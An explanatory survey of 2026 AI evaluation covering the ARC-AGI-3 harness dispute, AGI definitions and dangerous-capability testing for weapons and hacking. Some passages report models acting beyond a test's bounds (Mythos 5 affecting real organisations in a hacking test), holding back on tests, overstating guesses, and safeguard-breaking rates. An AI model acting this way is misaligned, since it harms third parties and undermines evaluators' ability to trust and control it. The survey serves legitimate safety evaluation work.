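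ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with short games. The model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It gets no instructions on what the keys do or what counts as winning, so it has to work out how the game works before it can plan. The designers allowed only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They kept 110 of the 135 games private and made these deliberately unlike the public ones.

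The score measures how many actions the model needs compared with a person:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here h is the human baseline for a level, and a is the number of actions the model took. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the ratio is one half and the model gets a quarter of the credit. If the model needs 100, it gets 1%. The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from distorting the result. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that matches the human baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 1 + 2 + 3 out of a possible 15, or 40%. A model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores only 25%, so a low score doesn't always mean the model failed to solve the games.

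"Humans can solve 100%" means that some people can solve each game, but a typical person might fail several. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline is the median performer among those who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up.

ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game as actions, so its score doesn't reflect how much a model thinks or what it learned before it started. Joscha Bach, a veteran AGI researcher quoted by Musser, argues that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer simple questions. ARC-AGI-3 can show that a model learns a new game in few moves, but not whether it needed that much data or computing power to do so.

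### GPT-6 Astra

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation initially refused to use any special harness for official results, because people can write so much advice into a harness that the score reflects their intelligence instead of the model's. In one of the foundation's tests, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

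OpenAI thought the policy understated its models' abilities. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on the games. The two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the two scores mentioned earlier, from tests ARC Prize ran in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, and 99.9% with the provider adapter. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with no extended reasoning. At the highest setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than people, and acknowledged that Astra had closed that gap.

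The standard harness is better for comparisons because it gives every company's model the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. The adapter shows what a customer can get from the model with its maker's own memory features. Those features contain no advice about the games, so the objection to the Duke harness applies less strongly to them.

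Comparing results across the two harnesses is a common mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. When both models used the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain in two months.

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% by late November. The benchmark is now saturated for the leading models, meaning their scores are too high for it to separate them. It still separates them from smaller models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 2.82%.

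Researchers also disagree about what made the games hard. The foundation designed them to test reasoning rather than perception, and took the Duke result as proof that models could read the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend more on perception than on planning. If so, scores have risen since March partly because models got better at reading large grids of numbers.

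ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI. It said at launch that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated this after the result. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most problems people face at work. A near-perfect score is strong evidence that Astra can learn small, unfamiliar systems quickly, but much weaker evidence that it could learn a new job over several months. Learning a job would depend on long-term memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues test but ARC-AGI-3 does not.

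### Whether AGI has arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra's release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said "AGI has arrived." The AGI Society pointed out a few days later that neither man had defined AGI or named a test for it, so it compared Astra with the tests researchers had proposed over the years.

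In this comparison, the answer depends heavily on the test. Some proposed tests involve conversation, while others involve original work or physical tasks such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Astra's published results also ranged from 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark to 41.4% on AutomationBench. For some tests, including Turing's, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

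Pooling evidence in this way can credit one system with what another did. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI presented a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow. But according to OpenAI, a more powerful internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. A company's systems may together do almost everything without any one of them being general.

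People can also reach Brockman's conclusion without Astra. Four academics at UC San Diego argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level general intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, presents their argument as an answer to the question Turing raised in 1950. Agüera y Arcas dates the arrival earlier, to the first models with a command of language. These positions are consistent with low scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, because a system can be general without matching an educated adult at everything. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the 2025 systems did not meet the scale's stricter definition because their abilities were so uneven.

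Gary Marcus, who co-wrote that stricter definition, answered Huang with a different test. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten substantially different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Setting the tasks and the pass mark in advance makes it harder for either side to change the definition once a new model appears. But the pass mark is also a total, so a system could reach it while failing two tasks completely.

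## The case for specific goals instead of AGI

Some researchers think the field should stop looking for the right definition of AGI and drop it as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) made this case at a leading machine-learning conference in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. The 16 authors, from universities, research groups and companies including Google, argue that making AGI a goal worsens six problems, which they call traps, in how researchers choose goals.

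| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a term and assume they share a goal |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present political or ethical choices as technical ones |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide which goals researchers adopt |
| Generality debt | Researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for |
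| Normalized exclusion | People with relevant knowledge or a stake in the outcome have no say |

Disagreement about what AGI means becomes a problem when people don't notice it. An investor, a regulator and a psychologist could all talk about "progress towards AGI" while the investor is thinking of profits, the regulator of danger and the psychologist of humanlike thought. Disagreement that people know about can be useful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite an argument that disagreement about what privacy means helps the idea adapt as technology changes.

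Vague terms also make experiments hard to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, researchers said a model that linked objects to their visual context showed signs of "imagination", which raises obvious doubts about construct validity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also complain that the field confuses exploratory research, which looks for ideas, with confirmatory research, which tests a prediction made in advance. If a company tries a new model on 20 tests and it does surprisingly well on three, those results are worth investigating. But if the company reports them as confirming progress towards AGI, nobody can say what result would have counted against the claim. Confirmatory research would need a prediction that could fail, such as that the model will beat its predecessor by ten points on a named planning test.

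The goal lottery affects which tests people care about. Top scores on popular benchmarks bring researchers reputation and money, even though the scores may reflect leaked questions or heavy tuning and are often poor evidence of how well a system works in real use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that the ARC-AGI benchmarks avoid this problem, because media attention gives developers another ranking to compete on.

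Generality debt is the trap most specific to AGI. Someone who calls a model general without saying what they mean by it postpones the work of testing it. The paper lists eight meanings of "general", and each requires a different test. A model might be general because it can already do many tasks, because developers could train it for any task, or because it copes with tasks unlike those in its training. A hospital may find out only after buying a "general" assistant that it can't write discharge letters. The paper also cites the objection that engineers can't test a system under its standard operating conditions if its makers advertise it for every environment.

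Choosing what to measure involves values as well. Hendrycks and colleagues' scale gives speed the same weight as mathematics, and no experiment could show that the two matter equally. OpenAI's definition refers to "economically valuable work", which could leave out unpaid care for relatives. The paper also objects to people being excluded from these choices. Few groups can afford the computing power for the largest models, and claims that AI can replace experts often reach the press without comment from those experts.

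Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals in highly specific terms, pursue many goals by many routes, and give other disciplines and the people AI affects a say in choosing those goals. Pursuing many goals could mean spreading computing power more evenly across projects instead of using most of it for AGI. If the field still wants one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

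They argue that "benefiting human beings" can be made specific, even though the phrase is at least as vague as "AGI", because researchers already have established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of particular people, such as patients. For example, a hospital can measure whether AI-written discharge letters lead to fewer medication errors without first defining human benefit.

The paper is less convincing on how much the goal of AGI adds to the traps. Its support is mostly examples, and several would be just as troubling without any mention of AGI. Developers also chase scores on narrow benchmarks, for example. Dropping AGI as a goal would probably remove some hype, but much of the bad science would remain.

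### Better definitions

One objection is that the field should keep AGI as its goal and define it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI* made progress by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. They also admit they can't rule out a version of the AGI goal that avoids the traps.

They would still drop AGI as a goal, partly because they worry that pursuing it draws attention away from what people need. People usually want AGI as a single vision to unite the field, which conflicts with pursuing many specific goals. The words "general" and "intelligence" also carry such large promises that companies can use them to seek power and resources, however carefully researchers define them.

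Events since then support the point about hype more than the point about specificity. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten components and DeepMind's ten faculties show that researchers can study AGI while still distinguishing between abilities. But Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang announced that AGI was here despite these better definitions.

Defenders of AGI can also point out that vague aims have guided fruitful research. Toner, who wants to retire the term, recalls that people coined it in the early 2000s as a contrast to systems that did one thing, such as reading postcodes or detecting card fraud. The term directed researchers towards much more flexible systems. Like Irving in the mountain range comparison, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that a vague term did no harm while the goal was distant.

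This history is a good reason not to dismiss AGI as a source of inspiration, but it doesn't show that one goal should dominate the field now. As a warning, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that the AI industry once invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, while deep learning was neglected for decades. However, this example supports variety in methods more than variety in goals, and people who want AGI already disagree about how to build it.

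### Three kinds of definition

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AGI is not a milestone", a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that nothing in particular follows when a company announces AGI, so businesses and governments shouldn't plan around the announcement. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that it worked and whose use transformed world politics. They expect that AGI's arrival won't be obvious and its effects won't be immediate.

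They were writing just after OpenAI released o3, which some commentators called AGI. They suggested that a more capable version of o3 could be superhuman at chess simply by downloading a chess engine. It might outperform people at enough tasks to meet some definitions of AGI, yet be unable to learn a new skill from experience without further training. They sorted definitions of AGI into three kinds and found a fault in each.

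Some definitions of AGI are based on AI's impact on the world, such as OpenAI's 2018 definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor think this is the kind of change that matters, but they call it a category error to test for it in a laboratory. For example, whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, and they think society should refuse. Impact also becomes visible only after people use the technology, which is too late to serve as a warning.

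This is a good argument against using a test of one model to certify an effect on the whole economy, but it is weaker against tests of particular jobs. Andrew Ng's proposed test, which gives a computer several days of a professional's work, could produce useful evidence before most employers adopt the system. The evidence would be incomplete, since a trial can't reproduce everything that happens in a real office.

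Some definitions of AGI are based on a system's internals, meaning whether it understands, reasons and learns as people do. Researchers can't easily observe this, so they use behaviour as a proxy, as in the Turing test. Developers then build systems that pass the test without having the humanlike qualities it was meant to reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI could transform the economy long before it resembles a person in every respect. They set these definitions aside because they are interested in AI's effects. A cognitive scientist has no reason to do the same, so this part of the argument depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

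The most common definitions of AGI are based on behaviour in controlled settings, usually benchmark scores. For instance, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines parity between humans and machines by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such definitions encourage developers to beat the benchmark without making anything useful. The objection is sound, but it can also apply to a narrow benchmark, such as one for legal drafting, so both broad and narrow tests should be designed carefully and interpreted cautiously.

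### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the common view of AGI as the point at which AI becomes dangerous confuses capability with power. They define capability as a property of the system itself, its capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. Power is the ability to change the environment, and it depends on what people allow the system to do. They find both in the description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, where proving unsolved theorems is a capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments are forms of power.

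If they are right, a capability score alone can't show how much harm a system could do. A medical model is more dangerous if it sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy than if a doctor has to sign each one. Evaluators would need to record a system's permissions alongside its score, and a hospital could restrict those permissions however capable the model was.

The distinction between capability and power is useful but not always clear, because capability can be a source of power. For example, a model that is very good at finding security flaws might gain access that nobody gave it. Advice can also be a source of power. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee company chiefs deferring to AI "oracles" on most big decisions. The post argues that such systems would be AGI or very close to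 it. If the chiefs almost always followed the advice, their formal control would mean little.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, and they want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary. Testing a model cannot confirm this forecast, because it is about how companies and governments will behave.

### The pace of change

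Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to take decades to transform the economy, because companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to adapt laws. Detecting AGI therefore matters less than it would if the transformation were immediate. Their longer essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" technologies. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, adds another source of delay. Products such as driverless cars have to fail in real conditions before developers can fix the failures, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

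AI has advanced very quickly since they wrote. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and more proofs followed, some from Google, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*. Four months earlier, Narayanan told a conference that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great Eureka moments of science. That judgment now looks much too cautious. The proof fits better with another claim from the same talk, that AI does best at tasks whose results are easy to verify, since a computer can check a formal proof line by line.

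A proof is much weaker evidence of how fast the economy will change, because that also depends on how quickly organizations such as hospitals can retrain their staff. Narayanan's talk offered more direct evidence on adoption. His team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. They counted an agent as reliable if it behaved consistently, handled small changes, detected its own failures and avoided irreversible damage. A company could hand tasks over to an agent with 70% accuracy if it always succeeded on the same 70% of them, but the agent would be nearly useless for unsupervised work if it failed unpredictably on any task.

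The forecast of slow adoption is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to do much of the adapting itself. A system that could pick up a company's unwritten rules the way a new employee does would remove one of the barriers Narayanan describes. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees that weak learning abilities limit what models can do at work today, but expects superintelligence by 2030. Faster learning wouldn't remove every delay. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

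Other forecasts vary widely. The 2025 essay recommended the researcher Ege Erdil's case for timelines of several decades. Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that by November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, only 14 years away, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

Narayanan estimated in 2026 that adaptation might take "a couple of decades", but made an exception for a break, such as AI improving itself, that could make future effects very different from past ones. This exception makes the forecast more reasonable but harder to test, because a sudden acceleration might count as the exception instead of as evidence against the theory.

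In place of AGI, Narayanan now distinguishes four developments: self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence. None guarantees any of the others. Narayanan agrees that AGI is already here in the economic sense, because existing models could transform the economy once people remove the barriers to using them. Separating the four also makes it clearer what to test. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted early warning of self-improvement and noted that AGI definitions don't capture it. Testing how well a model can do AI research would address that concern much more directly than an AGI score.

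### Broad measures without the AGI goal

Both arguments concern what researchers should aim for and how people should react to announcements, and they leave open whether anyone should measure broad ability. A government can reject economic growth as its main goal and still want to know the size of the economy. Similarly, researchers who gave up AGI as a goal could still want to know how broad their models' abilities are.

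Mowshowitz warns in *AI #197* (2026) that AI will gain capabilities people hadn't considered. A broad measure could give some notice of this. A sudden rise across many unrelated tests could prompt evaluators to look for new abilities, even if it didn't indicate which ones.

The designers of such a measure would still have to resolve the generality debt by specifying which tasks count, whether the models have seen similar tasks before and which people provide the comparison. The choice of people can change the result. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not randomly selected humans. A system that beats the average adult at accountancy might still be a poor accountant.

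A specific goal can also require a broad test. Toner suggests replacing AGI with milestones such as fully automated AI research, AI that is as adaptable as humans, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. To test adaptability, evaluators would need a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, much like those already used to measure general intelligence.

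## The case for testing named dangers

Safety researchers want specific tests because a model could be dangerous long before anyone would call it general. Someone who plans to break into a power company's computers needs a model that can find and exploit software flaws, whether or not it can also write poetry or remember yesterday's conversation. A very general model could still lack the one skill that a particular attack requires.

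Two models with similar general abilities can differ in a specific dangerous one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, says the model matched Claude Mythos 5 on many general evaluations in July and beat it on some, but was "substantially behind" at exploiting software flaws. A general score would have rated the two models about the same and hidden the difference that a security team most needed to know about.

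The gap soon closed. Anthropic had not specifically trained Opus 5 for hacking and thinks its skill probably came from general improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that by September the model equalled or beat the newer Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test it includes. A dangerous skill can lag behind general ability and then catch up without anyone aiming for it. That is a good reason to test for the skill directly and often, but it also makes general progress a warning sign.

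### The 2023 proposal

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for testing AI models for specific dangers. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Evaluators at the time measured bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but few tests covered harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models also kept showing skills that their developers had not predicted, so a company might accidentally create a model with dangerous skills.

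The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities a model might have: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself. Testers would check for these separately from the model's propensity to use them harmfully. Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused the model or it pursued harmful goals of its own. This assumption is cautious but sensible, since a developer can't know who will use a model, and tests of propensity are harder to trust, partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

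The list doesn't cleanly separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. It includes long-term planning, which a model also needs to organise a conference, but omits browsing the internet. Shevlane and colleagues also expected the worst dangers to come from several capabilities combined, and pointed out that a user can supply a missing skill or hire someone who has it. They left out harm from incompetence, so a medical model that misreads scans could pass every test on the list.

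Under this proposal, test results would affect decisions at each stage of development and release. A developer would test smaller models before a large training run, repeat the tests during the run, and pause if the results were worrying. It would then release the model gradually and keep testing it, because users find applications that nobody anticipated.

### How the method works

Testing begins with a threat description that specifies the attacker's skills and resources, the harm, and the help the model would give. "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to test because it leaves open who the terrorists are, what they already know and how much damage they could do.

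Next, evaluators look for the step that now stops people. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a novice has a 90% chance of success at four of them but only a 1% chance at the other. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.7%.

A model that makes the four easy steps certain raises this to 1%. If a model instead helps only with the hard step, raising the novice's chance there to 50%, the overall chance of success rises to about 33%. These are rough estimates because real attackers can retry a failed step, but they show why a high score on an easy step may mean very little.

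Experts disagree about which step in making a biological weapon is the hardest. Safety assessments have often relied on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire in a laboratory and can't easily write down. If acquiring that skill is the main barrier, a chatbot can do little to help. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that such assessments give a false sense of security, and cite a Norwegian extremist who succeeded at complex chemical work. One success shows that the barrier can be overcome, but not how many people fail. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-funded terrorist groups often fail.

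Testers can't ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they build a stand-in task that needs the same skill but has a harmless target. In biology, a model might work on a virus that causes no disease. In computer security, it might attack a simulated network. Testers also have to keep the test from affecting anything outside it. In nine of 43 runs of a British government hacking test with internet access, Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

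The next step is elicitation, which means prompting, equipping or training a model so that a test shows its full ability. A model that refuses to answer a question about weapons may still be able to answer it, and an attacker may find a way round the refusal. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, without the training or safeguards that make a model refuse. They also give it suitable tools, plenty of time and several attempts.

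Evaluators compare test results with a capability threshold, the level of a specific ability at which a developer or government has said it will act. Developers set thresholds for weapons, hacking and, more recently, automated AI research. The threshold should be set before the test, because a company that sets it afterwards can always choose one its model hasn't reached.

The last step is to choose safeguards that fit the threat, such as filters that block certain answers, checks on who may use the model, or stronger security around its weights (the files of numbers needed to run a copy).

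### Hard tests and easy tests

A model can fail a hard test for reasons that have little to do with its ability. The instructions may be poor, a tool may break, or the model may hold back. The test may also be harder than a real attack, since an attacker can help the model when it gets stuck.

Too few attempts can also mislead evaluators. According to TechInformed, British and American government evaluators gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed the attack once, which matters because an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success. At that success rate, a single attempt would have had a 90% chance of failing. Even ten failures in a row would have been compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

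An easy test has the opposite problem, because models that pose no danger pass it too. If the answers are in a textbook, a model that knows them adds little to what a library offers. Passing a hard test or failing an easy one is much more informative. If a well-equipped model can't manage even the simplest step of an attack, it is unlikely to manage the rest.

Developers can therefore use cheap, easy tests to clear models that fail them, and save expensive studies for models that pass. This works less well as models improve, because eventually they all pass the easy tests. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons, as Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes. When test results are inconclusive, it is reasonable to err on the side of caution, provided that the safeguards don't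 burden legitimate users too much.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's safety policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. The company treats Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as having reached the lower level, CB-1, but not CB-2.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Already known | Novel |
| Who gets help | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | A well-funded team |
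| What the model does | Helps significantly | Replaces one of a few world-leading specialists |
| Opus 5.5 | Treated as reached | Not reached |

Anthropic's reasoning relies heavily on comparing Opus 5.5 with the earlier Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the chemical and biological tests, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The evidence about Mythos 5.1 is therefore also relevant to Opus 5.5.

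On automated tests alone, Mythos 5.1 looked like an expert. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long planning tasks, where Anthropic regarded any score above 0.80 as notable. On a virology exam with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. It also matched the best of 57 people, recruited from the top of the US job market, at predicting and designing biological sequences. The data for that task were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

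Specialists who worked with the model were less impressed. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time and 4 meant it gave rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third chemist gave it 0. No expert in Anthropic's exercises has given any model a 4.

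Their comments explain how a model could do so well on the exam and still be unreliable to work with. It rarely had new ideas and kept returning to the same design. It accepted poor framings of problems without challenging them. It presented optimistic plans until someone objected, sometimes misreported the conclusions of published papers, and stated guesses as firm figures. Anthropic decided that a model with these faults could not replace a leading specialist. It called the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for making that decision.

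Anthropic applied the CB-1 label more as a precaution than as a finding. It says it is hard to be fully confident that Mythos 5.1 has reached this level, but the model is generally more capable than earlier ones it had already placed there. For CB-2, Anthropic did reach a judgment, and its account of the weaknesses is plausible, but the judgment rests on a small panel whose members disagreed widely. Most of the human testers also used an earlier, helpful-only version, which Anthropic suspects showed the weaknesses more strongly than the released model. Better prompts and harnesses reduced some of the weaknesses, so a determined team might get more out of the model than the panel did.

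Critics also object to the CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to cover help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but Anthropic rewrote it to require a substitute for world-leading expertise. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 called this a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it among policy changes as an "updated threshold". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new version "strictly harder" to reach and objects to the assumption that scarce expertise is the only barrier that matters.

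Mowshowitz is right that the new threshold is harder to reach, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but said that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The new threshold has had less practical effect than it might have, because Anthropic chose to give Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stricter biological safeguards than it had given Opus 5, though the threshold did not require them.

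### How much a model helps novices

CB-1 concerns people with only basic training, so the most direct evidence would come from an uplift trial. Researchers randomly assign novices to use either the model or only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do on a safe stand-in task. The difference between the groups matters more than the model group's score. A 60% success rate with the model would mean it had helped a lot if 10% of the internet-only group succeeded, but hardly at all if 58% did.

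These trials are slow and expensive, and small ones prove little. With 20 people in each group, six successes against two would look like a large effect but could easily be chance. Anthropic sometimes skips uplift trials for models that are no more capable than its best, because it considers the results unlikely to change its assessment. This is reasonable for one model, but over a series of releases, small improvements can add up while the last trial gets older.

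For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported an exercise that came closer to measuring how much the model helps non-specialists. The Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, and the other three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The evaluators concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

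The exercise shows that generalists with the model can come close to specialists with it. Every team had the model, so the exercise does not show how either group would have done without it, and five teams are too few to estimate the size of the effect. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, which suggests that it helped but does not replace a comparison group. The generalists also had doctorates in biology and worked with an AI expert, so they were far from novices.

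In the red-team exercises, users who knew how to challenge the model often caught its mistakes, while those who didn't carried the mistakes into later steps. Novices may therefore gain less from the model than its exam scores suggest. For now, this gives some protection, because the people who most need the model's help are the least able to check it. But that protection depends on the model being unreliable. A later model that flagged its guesses could be much more useful to a novice, even with no more knowledge of biology.

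### OpenAI and government testers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, makes a similar distinction. A model reaches "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, and "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model can also reach Critical by completing the whole process without human intervention, whereas Anthropic's CB-2 depends on whether the model can replace scarce expertise.

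OpenAI's recent tests reflect this interest in research that a model can do by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of them. In one, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. In another, it invents methods for prediction problems in biology, and graders mark novelty separately from accuracy. In the third, an outside company measures how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms the model can carry out alone.

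Splitting research into parts like this can show which part a model still can't do, while an expert's overall rating may not. But a model could do each part well and still fail to combine them. Poor strategic judgment, one of the faults Anthropic's reviewers found, would be easy to miss in separate tests.

Governments can test models from companies that they don't control. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which included the network attack. Moonshot was then about to release Kimi K3's weights for anyone to download. According to The Decoder, the institutes also measured how far models could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 was far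 behind, although it beat GLM-5.2, another Chinese model with downloadable weights.

The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block work on attacks, which makes the lower score less reassuring. A stronger model that reliably refuses may help a criminal less than a weaker one that cooperates, so capability scores and safeguard tests are most useful together.

### What specificity makes possible

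A developer can learn from a general intelligence score that a model is powerful, but not which of its capabilities to restrict. Testing for named dangers allows much narrower restrictions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% while still barring sensitive work in virology and toxicology, the subjects that worried it most. A student revising genetics, for example, could get help again. In computer security, Opus 5's safeguards let users search source code for flaws, which helps defenders, but block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers do more often than defenders.

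Outsiders can also check whether safeguards work against a named danger. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt will break a model's safeguards on biological weapons. In November 2026, that chance was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone would have an even chance of breaking Astra's safeguards within 24 tries. In practice, attempts resemble one another, and a company can ban an account that keeps trying.

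Such results can go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests using 542 biology prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Safeguards also don't always cover every conversation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026.

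Developers can go further and try to leave a dangerous skill out of the model. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, because users can run them without the company's filters and train away their refusals. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its training. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

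The cut didn't make the model bad at programming in general. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just below Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and above GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). Moonshot could target one ability and measure the effect of removing the material because it had a test for that ability.

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but its predecessor, Kimi K3, had failed 66.7%, so they removed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Much of what a model needs for hacking is probably ordinary skill at reading and writing code, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to train the missing material back in, and Moonshot can't recall the copies.

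## Whether one general ability lies behind the scores

Claude Opus 5 was weak at hacking, but its general scores didn't show this, which is a reason to test abilities separately. Its successor soon caught up in hacking, though, which suggests that abilities tend to rise together.

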